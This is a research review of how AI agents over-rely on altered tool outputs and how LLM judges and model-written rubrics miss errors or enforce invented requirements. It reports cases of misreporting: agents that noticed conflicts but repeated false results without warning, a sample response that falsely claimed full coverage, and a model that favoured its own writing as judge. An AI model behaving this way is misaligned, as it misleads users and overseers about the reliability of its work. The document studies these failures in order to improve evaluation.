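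The researchers changed the results before the agents saw them. In one search result, they replaced the name of Germany's current chancellor with that of his predecessor, Olaf Scholz. In one summary, they described the Transformer, a design for language models, as using convolution instead of attention. In arithmetic, they multiplied or divided the output by a fixed factor and sometimes reversed its sign.

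The adoption rate is how often the false content reached the agent's final answer once a tool had delivered it. The override rate counts only items the model had answered correctly at least two times out of three without a tool. The table gives the averages for plausible errors, including those from a later test with long documents.

| Tool and task | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
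| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search, factual questions | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent, document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution, arithmetic | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Sub-agent, questions about long documents | 40.3% | 94.7% | 91.9% |

When an answer changes often, an agent should usually use a fresh search result rather than its memory, so a high adoption rate is not always a fault. But the override rate was still 54% for facts that never change. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to a monkey called Albert II after seeing altered results.

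Arithmetic gives clearer evidence of over-reliance because the models could usually solve the problems themselves. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems without the tool, but false tool outputs replaced 49% to 60% of the answers they could get right. Across all the models, the override rate was 51% when the false number kept its sign and 16% when the sign was reversed. A reversed sign is easy to notice, so some models did reject obviously wrong results.

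The 91.9% override rate on long documents is less alarming than it looks. Seven models answered four-option multiple-choice questions using a report from a sub-agent that had read the document. The models could not see the document, so they could not check the report. Some of their correct answers without a report were probably guesses, too. A model guessing at random would be right in at least two of three tries on about 16% of questions.

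Trusting these reports was also a good policy on average. The models answered 99.2% of questions correctly with correct reports and 40.3% without a report. Under the break-even formula from the previous section, reports would improve overall accuracy if more than about 40% of them were correct. A sub-agent's report can almost completely determine a model's answer, but this does not necessarily mean the model has poor judgement.

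Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 questions with four other models: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. These models adopted 49% to 59% of the false answers, and their override rates were 33% to 40%. The override rates are imprecise because they are based on one unaided answer per question; for Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval is 14% to 55%.

These agents answered questions rather than judged answers, so their rates may not apply to model judges. A judge receives a finished answer, and its instructions usually call for scrutiny. In the arithmetic task, the prompt told the agents to use the code tool. Six models adopted 40% of the false numbers from that tool but only 2% of similar numbers from the user. However, the models had a tool to call only when the number came from the tool, so the label on the number may not explain the gap. Whether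 information came from a tool or the user mattered much less for search results and summaries.

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) tested agents on a task closer to judging, sorting scientific papers into subject categories. The agents could consult a separate program that predicted each paper's category. The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, was still small. Its answers matched the program's prediction 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, although the prediction was right for only 30% to 71% of papers, depending on the type of case. The program also offered a score meant to show when its prediction might be wrong. In 83% of cases, the agent called the program once, read the prediction and never looked at the score.

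This is a clear failure to check, but ignoring the program would have been worse, because without tools the same model was right on only 16% to 42% of papers. Agreement with the program rose from about 60% to 98% as the models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). All of these models are small, so the trend may not continue in the most capable ones.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

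Some agents notice a problem and repeat the false result anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind answers that contained false results. For arithmetic, the reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these cases and included the correct number in 73% and 64%.

This resembles the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, and it goes beyond a failure to look. The tool applied the same alteration every time, so an agent that reran its code would have got the same wrong result. That could look like confirmation, and may have made the false number more convincing.

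The evidence for other models is weaker. GPT and Gemini provide only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts that the reasoning contained. Two GPT models mentioned conflicts in 4% and 14% of arithmetic cases. The Gemini rates were 60% and 67%, but they come from only five and three summaries. The researchers also counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts, so some of these mentions may not have concerned the false number.

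Agents that questioned their tools rarely said so in their final answers. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the final answers with false content included a warning, or 1.5% when the model Muse-Glimmer-30B is excluded.

### Commission errors that look like omissions

An auditor who misses a fault by following a false assurance makes a commission error, because the assurance is explicit advice. The misses that Liu and Gao attribute to false assurances therefore differ from those of mammogram readers who overlook a cancer because the software has not marked it.

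In another condition of Liu and Gao's experiment, closer to the mammogram case, some models received true notes that raised concerns about other parts of the function but left out the operation involved in the fix. Compared with no notes, this changed accuracy by 0 and 1 points in the two DeepSeek configurations they tested. The omission had no measurable effect overall, but these figures combine flawed and fixed functions, so a rise in correct "safe" verdicts could hide a fall in the detection of flaws.

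A small preliminary experiment hints at omission errors. deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without notes and in 11 with notes. When the researchers presented the same notes as a checklist, the number fell to five or six. The model called more functions safe after completing the checklist. The drop needs confirmation because the experiment used only 30 pairs.

A model can also err by reading too much into a tool's accurate approval. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which studies when agents should decline to act, describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash used a tool to verify some evidence. The tool approved the evidence but did not assess whether the locations in it were physically plausible. Gemini treated the approval as settling that question too, and concluded that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment".

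The code models resisted false alarms more than false reassurance, but people do not always do so. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment often followed false alarms. They had to open a drug reference to check an alert, whereas the models already had all the code in their prompt, which may have made alarms easier for the models to reject. The readers in Yan Chen's mammography experiment and the Maryland judges in cases of violent crime behaved more like the models.

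## Do model judges miss errors that the rubric does not mention?

Model judges usually miss such errors when they check an answer one criterion at a time. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single clinical errors in medical answers and found that most of the errors left the rubric score unchanged. This is mostly not automation bias, because the judge's task is only to check the listed criteria. With or without a rubric, model judges also notice false information much more often than missing information.

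### Planting one error in an answer

Farrow and colleagues used HealthBench, a collection of about 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI's model o3 answered 500 of them, and a second model then made copies of the answers, each with one planted error. One original answer advised giving a child with an ear infection a painkiller "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen". The altered copy recommended one like aspirin, which can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in children.

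The researchers used 13 kinds of error, including wrong diagnoses, wrong dosages and wrong thresholds, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. The model that planted the errors did not see the rubrics. Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, read 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. For wrong dosages and thresholds, they thought so in every review.

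GPT-4.1 then scored both versions of each answer with the same rubric, checking each criterion in a separate call. The researchers repeated the test on HealthBench Professional, which contains clinicians' own queries, and on LiveMedBench, which contains real cases from the internet. Physicians wrote the rubrics for both HealthBench tests, and language models wrote those for LiveMedBench.

### How often the score changed

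Farrow and colleagues measured how well the scores told the two versions apart with a number called paired AUROC:

paired AUROC = (pairs where the original scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose that in ten pairs, the original scores higher in three, the altered version scores higher in one, and the two tie in six. Each tie counts as half, so the paired AUROC is (3 + 6/2)/10 = 0.6. It would be 1 if the original always scored higher, and 0.5 means the scores identify the original no better than a coin flip.

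| Test | Who wrote the rubrics | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered version scored higher | Paired AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Physicians | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | Language models | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common outcome on all three tests, so the HealthBench figure of 0.599 does not mean that the judge caught 60% of the errors. When GPT-4.1 graded the same HealthBench pairs a second time, 13% of them changed outcome, so many of the cases where the altered version scored higher were probably noise. If noise helps and hurts the altered version equally often, the planted errors lowered the score in about 20% of HealthBench pairs (31.1 minus 11.2). The same calculation gives about 9% for LiveMedBench and 3% for HealthBench Professional.

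Changing the judge made only a modest difference. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.656 and GLM 5.2 reached 0.619, compared with 0.608 for GPT-4.1. Ties were still the most common outcome for each judge.

The problem is not limited to model-written rubrics, since physicians wrote the rubrics with both the best and the worst results. The three tests do not allow a fair comparison of rubric authors, though, because their questions differ, GPT-5.4 rather than GPT-4.1 judged HealthBench Professional, and the rubrics for that test have only about two criteria each, compared with about eleven for HealthBench. Within HealthBench, longer rubrics produced fewer ties but no higher AUROC, because the extra criteria moved scores in both the right and the wrong direction.

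### Which errors the rubrics covered

Whether a planted error lowered the score depended largely on whether the rubric's author had foreseen it. Three language models labelled which of HealthBench's question-specific criteria concerned the content that each planted error had changed. By these labels, 66% of the altered answers had no criterion concerning the changed content.

| Planted error | Altered answers with no relevant criterion | Paired AUROC |
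| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent problem treated as minor | 24% | 0.846 |
| Critical advice left out | 35% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 41% | 0.593 |
| Wrong treatment | 45% | 0.774 |
| Wrong dosage | 72% | 0.541 |
| Wrong threshold | 88% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 95% | 0.516 |

A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but can hardly list every number that an answer might get wrong. As a result, the rubrics were close to useless for catching wrong dosages and thresholds, the errors that the clinical reviewers all considered important. But missing criteria do not explain everything, since AUROC was much lower for answers that left out critical advice than for those with wrong treatments, even though most of the former had a relevant criterion.

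Another experiment by Farrow and colleagues shows how much the fact-checking criteria contribute. It used MedHallu, a set of medical research questions that each come with a correct answer and a false one. The rubrics came from RubricHub, which uses language models to write long, specific rubrics, and had about 29 criteria per question. On the 195 hardest pairs, GPT-4.1 reached a paired AUROC of 0.792 with the full rubrics. Removing the criteria that checked a specific fact, 79% of the total, lowered the AUROC to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

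The full rubrics had an unusual advantage here, because RubricHub had received most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. The fall is also weak evidence of over-reliance. The score is the sum of the judge's verdicts on each criterion, so removing criteria removes their verdicts whether or not a shorter list would have made the judge less careful.

### Is this over-reliance?

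Most of these misses are the expected result of grading each criterion separately. As with the bicarbonate rubric in the first section, the judge can mark every criterion correctly while the evaluation still misses a dangerous error. In an example from Farrow and colleagues, two answers that differ only in dose get the same score if no criterion covers the dose, even though one gives a hundred times the safe amount.

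GPT-4.1 might well have noticed many of the errors if asked to look for them. The MedHallu experiment also tested a general rubric that listed requirements such as medical accuracy but gave no facts about the particular question. GPT-4.1 had to use its own knowledge and scored 0.933 on the easiest pairs and 0.641 on the hardest. MedHallu's false answers are false throughout, so they may be easier to spot than a single changed number. But the result suggests that checking one listed requirement at a time can leave much of a judge's knowledge unused.

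HealthBench also has general criteria, 34 of which recur across many questions. Taken individually, these 34 separated original answers from altered ones only slightly better than chance (0.541). A judge that misses an error that a criterion covers in general terms has made a mistake, but an omission in the rubric did not cause it.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) weakly suggests that the rubric itself affects verdicts. A program that saw only the rubric's text, not the answer, predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. However, some criteria are harder to meet than others, so the program could probably do this even if the judge never made a mistake. The paper does not claim that the rubric's wording caused the verdicts.

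### Judges without a rubric

A model judge can miss a problem even when no checklist limits what it checks. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* using AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Hospitals and vendors can use a model judge to compare the note with the transcript. The judge in this study received both documents and no faulty aid.

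The researchers first needed complete notes from which they could remove facts. Language models listed the facts established in each transcript and repaired a reference note until it contained them. The researchers then made copies with one fact removed, added or altered. Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes often repeat information. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check by other models. The final comparison used 293 notes with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

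They tried eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT model. The versions differed in what the judge had to check, whether it gave a yes/no verdict or a score, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. The table shows how well each version told a flawed note from its correct twin, on the same scale as paired AUROC.

| What the judge had to check | Added or altered content | Omissions |
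| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the transcript supports the note | 0.875–0.944 | 0.500–0.582 |
| Support, and whether anything important is missing | 0.792–0.939 | 0.539–0.634 |

Across all eight versions, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The judges in the first row had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores are not failures. But an explicit instruction helped another judge, already in commercial use, only a little. Its original prompt stated that omissions are not errors, and it scored 0.518 on them. Deleting that statement changed the score to 0.505, and adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 0.556. Narrow instructions therefore explain only a small part of the gap between omissions and other errors.

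The scores compare two versions of the same note, but a judge in ordinary use sees only one. Given only one version, the two yes/no judges that had to check for completeness flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with an omission. They also flagged 32% of the complete notes, so a flag was very weak evidence of an omission.

Some of the missed omissions may not matter much. In 57 of the 293 notes, the removed fact still appeared elsewhere, often under another heading, and a judge could reasonably pass such a note. The best of the eight versions scored 0.526 on these notes and 0.690 on notes where the fact did not appear anywhere. Even 0.690 is far below its score of 0.939 on added or altered content.

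The gap also appeared with a Google Gemini judge, which scored 0.683 on omissions and 0.961 on other errors when it had to check for both. This judge was more useful on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and 2% of complete ones. The GPT judges had answered without reasoning first. When one of them was allowed to reason at length, its score on a smaller set of omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670, but its score on other errors also rose. How often judges catch omissions therefore depends on the model and its settings, while the gap between the two kinds of error has been more stable.

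Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and no independent clinicians have confirmed that the omissions they planted would count as faults in a real note. Most of the notes with omissions came from a later stage of the project than the notes with added or altered content, so differences in how the notes were made could affect the comparison. The gap grew slightly when the researchers counted only omissions from the later stage.

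### Why missing information is harder to notice

Fox and colleagues' proposed explanation is that an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. A judge can compare a false statement with the transcript and find no support for it, but it has no statement to start from when asked whether anything is missing.

They draw on *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tested language models outside medicine. By their account, models compared a document with an edited copy and had to identify what had changed. For inserted text, the models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% on F1, which combines the share of changes a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. For deleted text, their scores were 56.9% lower on average.

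*AbsenceBench* attributes the difference to the attention mechanism in language models. Attention matches the text being processed against text elsewhere in the prompt, and a deleted passage leaves nothing in the edited copy to match. In support of this, placing a marker wherever text was missing recovered much of the lost performance. But a marker also shows the model where to look, so it would probably help even if attention were not the cause. An evaluator cannot use this method because it would need to know where the gaps are.

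Judges may also miss omissions because checking whether a note is complete takes more work than checking whether it is accurate. A judge can check accuracy by going through the statements in the note, but to check completeness it has to go through a longer transcript, decide which facts matter and look for each one in the note. The transcript in the judge's prompt contains the missing fact, but also many facts that a good note would leave out.

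People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study led by Joshua Biro in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, but only about a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is only suggestive, because Fox and colleagues did not have physicians review the notes in their own study, and the two tasks differ.

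### An incomplete rubric or an inattentive judge

A judge with a rubric can miss a problem because the rubric does not cover it or because the judge is poor at noticing that something is absent. These causes are easy to confuse because either can produce what looks like an omission error.

The lack of a relevant criterion can often explain why a judge misses a wrong dosage that the rubric doesn't mention. Difficulty noticing absent information cannot explain this error, because the wrong dosage is present in the answer. When an answer leaves out advice, however, the judge may fail to notice even if the rubric mentions that advice.

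Farrow and colleagues found signs of the second problem. They gave GPT-4.1 an explicit criterion stating that the answer leaves out a critical step, instruction or safeguard. GPT-4.1 applied it to only 2.2% of the 226 answers from which they had removed one. A similar criterion for wrong treatments caught 62% of them. The ordinary HealthBench rubrics did better on the 226 answers, lowering the score in 34% of cases and raising it in 11%, probably because many of their criteria name the particular advice an answer should contain.

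Judges can miss an error even when the rubric has a relevant criterion. Taken individually, the criteria that concerned the altered content had an AUROC of only 0.609. Some of those verdicts may have been correct. The researchers counted a criterion as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug, but a criterion that only requires the drug's name is still met when the dose is wrong. However, judges also overlook explicit requirements. In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, a judge accepted a table row that contained the market, the study period and the main conclusion but lacked fields that the criterion required.

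### How to test for over-reliance on an incomplete rubric

Neither study shows whether an incomplete rubric makes a judge miss errors that it would otherwise catch. Farrow and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 without a rubric on 380 pairs whose rubric scores had tied, and it flagged most of the planted errors. But it also checked each claim against web search results, so the missing rubric was not the only difference. Fox and colleagues did not give their main judges an incomplete rubric. A suitable experiment would show the same judge the same errors with no rubric, with a rubric that covers the error, and with a rubric that omits it.

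The instructions would have to ask the judge to assess the whole answer in all three conditions, and the judge would have to see all the criteria at once. Otherwise, a miss could mean only that the judge had followed its instructions. The table uses made-up detection rates to show how three different judges might behave.

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric covers the error | Rubric leaves it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
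| Relies too much on the rubric | 60% | 85% | 40% |
| Uses the rubric but keeps checking | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| Rarely notices this kind of error alone | 10% | 85% | 10% |

All three judges do worse when the rubric omits the error than when it covers it, so comparing only those two conditions would not reveal over-reliance. The condition without a rubric shows how the judges differ. The first judge catches 60% of the errors without a rubric and 40% with the incomplete one, so the incomplete rubric makes it miss at least a third of the errors it catches alone. The second judge does no worse with the incomplete rubric than without one, and the third catches few errors even without a rubric. A judge that did badly even when the rubric covered the error would have trouble applying criteria, which is a different problem.

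Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment made the key comparison for people, between having a silent aid and having no aid. Liu and Gao's checklist experiment made a similar comparison for a model, but its 30 pairs of functions are too few to answer the question.

HealthBench could supply the material for a larger test. Farrow and colleagues have already labelled which criteria concern each planted error, so an experimenter could create the incomplete rubrics by deleting those criteria. Replacing them with irrelevant criteria would keep the length the same, in case a longer prompt is distracting. The judge should also see the unaltered answers in every condition, since a rubric might make it more lenient towards all answers rather than more likely to miss particular errors. The planted errors should include both false statements and missing advice, because if a judge rarely notices missing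 advice without a rubric, adding one could not make it much worse.

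## Do model judges enforce requirements that another model invented?

When instructed to apply a rubric, model judges usually enforce requirements that another model invented. In one experiment, judges failed about 96% of correct reports, mainly because a model-written rubric included unnecessary requirements. But an imperfect rubric can still be better than none, and a judge that enforces a pointless requirement may only be following its instructions.

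### How a model writes a rubric and a judge applies it

A rubric-writing model receives the task and a prompt that explains what a rubric should look like. It may also receive a reference answer, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work, where models wrote 7 to 20 items for each question. In the main method that *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests, the model receives only the user's request and a prompt to list both stated and implied requirements and sort them into hard constraints, core parts of the task, optional points of style, and pitfalls.

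A judge then uses the list to compare two responses. It marks each response as meeting or failing each item, gives a reason for each mark, and picks a winner. Its instructions are to base the evaluation on the checklist alone.

Implied requirements leave the most room for invention. A request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes, although it mentions neither. A model that looks for such requirements may also add some that the user would not care about.

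### How model-written criteria differ from human ones

Zhang and colleagues had two experts independently write a rubric for each request without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer combined their lists, which usually had four to six items. The researchers then compared these rubrics with those generated by five published methods.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Experts' criteria recovered | Generated criteria that matched none of the experts' |
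| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The longer lists recovered more of the experts' criteria, but never much more than half. CheckEval did best, perhaps because it starts from broad criteria chosen by people.

The last column overstates how much the models invented. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject nearly the same responses as an expert's criterion, so a broader version of the same idea did not count. Another model rated how necessary each criterion was, and it put 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the experts' criteria in the lowest category, for irrelevant or made-up requirements. Many of the unmatched criteria were therefore probably reasonable, though the experts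 did not consider them essential.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared model-written and physician-written criteria on HealthBench, the health conversations that Farrow and colleagues used. With the small model Qwen3-14B, about 56% of each set of criteria had no close counterpart in the other.

In one example, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby. The model's rubric is more general and rewards recommending a rapid transfer to a better-equipped hospital and listing danger signs.

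The model's rubric also penalises good advice in five of its ten criteria. The judge adds up the points for every criterion that an answer meets, and one of these five gives −5 points to an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications" without professional care. The five penalties add up to −17 and the other five criteria add up to +17, so an answer that met all ten would score zero. Recommending risky home treatment would raise that answer's score by five points. The physicians' negative criteria describe actual faults, such as advising someone to pull strongly on the baby's head.

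Reversed criteria like these may help explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.04 under the model's rubrics but 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics (the maximum is 1). The two sets of scores were only moderately correlated (0.43).

Models write criteria more like people's when the criteria are general and apply to a whole type of task, such as coherence for summaries. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) gave GPT-4o only a task description and found that 80% to 100% of its distinct criteria corresponded to human ones, depending on the dataset. Specific criteria are harder to write, partly because the model must decide which of many possible requirements matter. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which builds rubrics for legal work, argues that choosing among candidate criteria is a greater obstacle than generating them.

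A rubric can match human criteria and still not be useful, though. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that many checklist items that did not bring a judge's scores closer to human ratings still overlapped with human-written items.

A rubric written by a model may also reflect the model's own taste. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 wrote text and rubrics, then used the rubrics to judge its own text and expert human writing. It gave its own text an average of 7.6 and the expert writing 3.4. After a second model revised the rubric-writing prompt using examples of expert writing, the averages changed to 2.7 for the model's text and 5.0 for the expert writing. The original rubrics had therefore contributed to the preference for model-written text, but the revised rubrics were not a neutral standard either, because they were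 tuned to favour human writing.

### Is a model-written rubric better than none?

Model-written rubrics made judges more accurate on a benchmark of 1,147 response pairs that Zhang and colleagues built. The pairs cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety, and people had already picked the better response in each. Seven models judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with one written by experts.

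| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Experts' rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Self-written rubrics improved every judge's accuracy, though by less than five points for five of the seven. The experts' rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. Each judge applied both kinds of rubric, so the difference must come mainly from what the rubrics contained. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen expert criteria per request, well above its result with a full rubric of its own.

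The gap may be smaller on ordinary responses, because the researchers chose pairs that were likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse response was much longer or better formatted. They selected some pairs because model judges had reasoned badly about them, and models may also write poor rubrics for such cases. The small gains over no rubric are also uncertain, because judges with a rubric had to assess each item in writing, which could have helped regardless of what the rubric contained.

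Rubrics can also make judges less accurate. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 difficult response pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone, and 66.8% with rubrics it had written after seeing sample responses. Prompt-only rubrics lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four combinations of two judges and two datasets. Rubrics written with sample responses slightly lowered accuracy in every combination except GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

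The way the judges used the rubrics may explain part of the disagreement. In Shen and colleagues' study, the judges checked each criterion separately, and the response with the higher total won. Judges cannot compensate for a poor criterion under this method, and it can produce ties like those Farrow and colleagues found. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the judges saw the whole list and both responses, and always had to choose a winner.

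### When the best answer is to refuse

A rubric that takes a request literally can penalise an honest answer. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for a Java program to convert SQL database queries to MongoDB's format and "handle all the cases", which is unrealistic because SQL has so many features. One response supplied a partial converter and claimed it covered everything. The other explained the problem and supplied code for a limited set of queries.

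The experts' rubric required the response to acknowledge that "all cases" was unrealistic and to state which queries it supported. The model's rubric treated "all cases" as a requirement and called for particular software libraries the user had not mentioned. The judge using the model's rubric rejected the honest response as incomplete and accepted the misleading one.

In a similar case, a user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The generated rubric led the judge to prefer a response that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate.

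Newer models still write rubrics with this weakness. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics from eleven models on tasks where the evidence cannot support the requested conclusion. The rubrics scored an unsupported answer at least as high as an honest one in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which model checked the answers. *Rubricon* (2026), a rubric-writing system, explicitly guards against this by prompting the model to drop or rephrase criteria that would punish a response for pointing out a gap.

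The database case alone does not show that the rubric caused the wrong verdict, since the judge might have preferred the same response without it. On safety, for example, judges using generated rubrics picked the better response in only 25% to 39% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues blame rubrics that fail to require a refusal, but the judges did about as badly without rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 32.9% with no rubric and 31.3% or 35.0% with generated ones, depending on the method. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 33.8% with no rubric and between 31.3% and 38.8% with generated ones.

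The largest of these differences is about four pairs, out of only about 80 safety pairs. The generated rubrics failed to correct an existing weakness but did not clearly make it worse. The experts' rubrics did correct it, raising DeepSeek-v3.2 to 95.0%.

### Checks that fail nearly every correct report

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied invented requirements more directly in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. They made up inventories of 12 companies' cloud computing systems and planted two security problems in each. A good report had to identify both without exaggerating or adding false problems. The first test used 24 correct reports and 48 with a single flaw, such as a missing problem or one assigned to the wrong part of the system.

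For each system, one of the researchers wrote six yes/no checks and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check. The judge rejected all the flawed reports with either set, but it passed 95.8% of the correct ones with the hand-written checks and 4.2% with the model-written checks.

Changing the judge made little difference. With Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as judges, 96% to 100% of correct reports passed the hand-written checks and 0% to 4% passed the model-written ones. The judge mattered much more when the rubric was vague. When each judge rated reports from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness, and only top marks counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports and Opus 79.2%.

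One system had a publicly readable folder of payroll files, and logging was switched off for the account that held them. A correct report described both problems. It failed a shorter rubric by the same model, which also required the report to:

- recommend closing public access to the folder
- mention that logging was off on a second account
- mention missing safeguards against accidental deletion.

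The first item goes beyond reporting the problems, and the researchers treated the other two as optional observations.

Calling these requirements "invented" is slightly unfair, because the model largely lacked information about the intended standard. The prompt for the shorter rubric specified that incomplete reports should fail, but not that recommendations and minor observations were optional. The researcher who wrote the other checks knew which problems and errors had been planted. A security expert who had only the inventory might also have asked for recommendations. After the model saw 36 reports labelled as good or bad, it revised the rubric, and the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to more than 80%.

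The length of the list does not explain the result either, since only 20.8% of correct reports passed the first four of the twelve checks, which the model had ranked as most important. All the judges and rubric writers were Claude models, so other companies' models might produce different requirements.

### How small errors add up

A rubric can reject many good answers even if each check looks reasonable on its own. Suppose that ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, and that their mistakes are independent. If a report must pass every check, the share of correct reports that pass is:

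0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

40% of correct reports fail, even though each check passes 95% of them. Allowing one failed check would raise the pass rate to about 91%. On a larger set of 108 reports, Asgari and colleagues found that this change raised the pass rate under the shorter model-written rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%. But a flawed report that fails only one check would also pass.

A test set with too many flawed items can hide the problem. Accuracy combines two rates:

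accuracy = share flawed × flawed reports caught + share correct × correct reports passed

On the larger set, the shorter model-written rubric caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. The hand-written rubric caught 83.3% of flawed reports and passed 97.2% of correct ones. It caught fewer because it missed all 12 reports that left out a real problem its author had not known about. The table shows the accuracy these rates would give on two test sets.

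| Make-up of the test set | Model-written rubric | Hand-written rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% flawed, 50% correct | 52% | 90% |
| 90% flawed, 10% correct | 89% | 85% |

On the second test set, the model-written rubric looks better even though it rejects almost everything. Researchers often create test sets by planting errors, so they can easily end up with too few correct items. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this mistake.

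### Checklists compared with free-form verdicts

The same judge can be too lenient without a checklist. When Asgari and colleagues asked three judges only whether each security report was correct, the judges passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that left out one of the planted problems. A checklist helps here because it names the problems the judge should look for.

The researchers repeated the comparison on two human-labelled datasets. SummEdits contains conversation summaries, some with factual errors, and RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries, some with statements that their sources do not support. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset and ranked them by importance.

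| Grading method | SummEdits, good passed | SummEdits, flawed caught | RAGTruth, good passed | RAGTruth, flawed caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| First 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| All 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

With checklists, judges caught more flawed items but also wrongly failed more good ones. With three checks, the tradeoff was modest. With ten checks on RAGTruth, the judge rejected about 32 more of the 80 good responses and caught only five or six more of the 80 flawed ones. That might be worthwhile where a missed error would be very harmful, but not for ordinary grading.

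RAGTruth is a fairer test of the rubric writer than the security reports, because Opus's prompt allowed responses to include anything the source directly implied. One of Opus's checks still prohibited inferences that "go beyond what the source directly supports", and the judge used it to fail just over half of the good answers to questions. Those answers often had to combine several passages, which requires some inference. But the check's wording is close to the prompt's standard, so the judge's strict reading may have contributed as much to these failures as the rubric did.

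### Predicting a verdict from the rubric alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* provides weaker evidence that criteria influence verdicts. It trained a program to predict whether a judge would mark a HealthBench criterion as met, using only the criterion's text. The program's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts) was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses, compared with 50% for guessing. Criteria marked "not met" tended to be longer and to contain words such as "fail" and "not".

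Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so the researchers also tested whether the judge responded to a criterion's meaning. They reversed criteria while keeping the responses the same, and the verdict changed as expected in only 17% of cases for one set of responses and 32% for another.

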